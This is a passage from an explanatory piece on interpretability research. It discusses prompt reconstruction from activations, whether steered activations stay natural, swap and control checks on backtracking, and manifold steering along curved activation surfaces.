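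Mishra and colleagues also used three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters to test an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations, token by token. It worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When the researchers forced it to choose the closest token at each step, it usually reconstructed the original prompt, which then produced the unsteered behaviour.

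The theorem applies to a push of any size, so it can't be used to tell a harmless change from one that disrupts the model. A marker study needs the changed activation to be close enough to natural ones for the later layers to work as usual, and the researchers leave the question of closeness to future work. The same argument probably applies to a swap. In the ECG example, there may be no prompt that produces (1.1, 1.3), even though its component of 1.58 comes from a real sentence.

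A swap at least avoids the largest changes to the activation, because it always sets the component to a value that occurs with the matching prompt. The researcher can also check whether the new activation is further from its nearest natural neighbours than those neighbours usually are from each other, and whether a control change of the same size affects backtracking. If the control leaves backtracking at 0.54 while the real swap lowers it to 0.43, unnaturalness alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

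*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes another way to keep steering closer to natural activations. In tasks such as finding the day four days after Monday, the activations for neighbouring concepts lay along a curved surface. Steering along that surface produced outputs more like the model's natural ones than steering in a straight line did. If the activations for "possibly", "probably" and "certainly" also lie on a curve, a straight line from "possibly" to "certainly" could miss the natural activations for "probably". Recording the activations for all three words would show whether it does.
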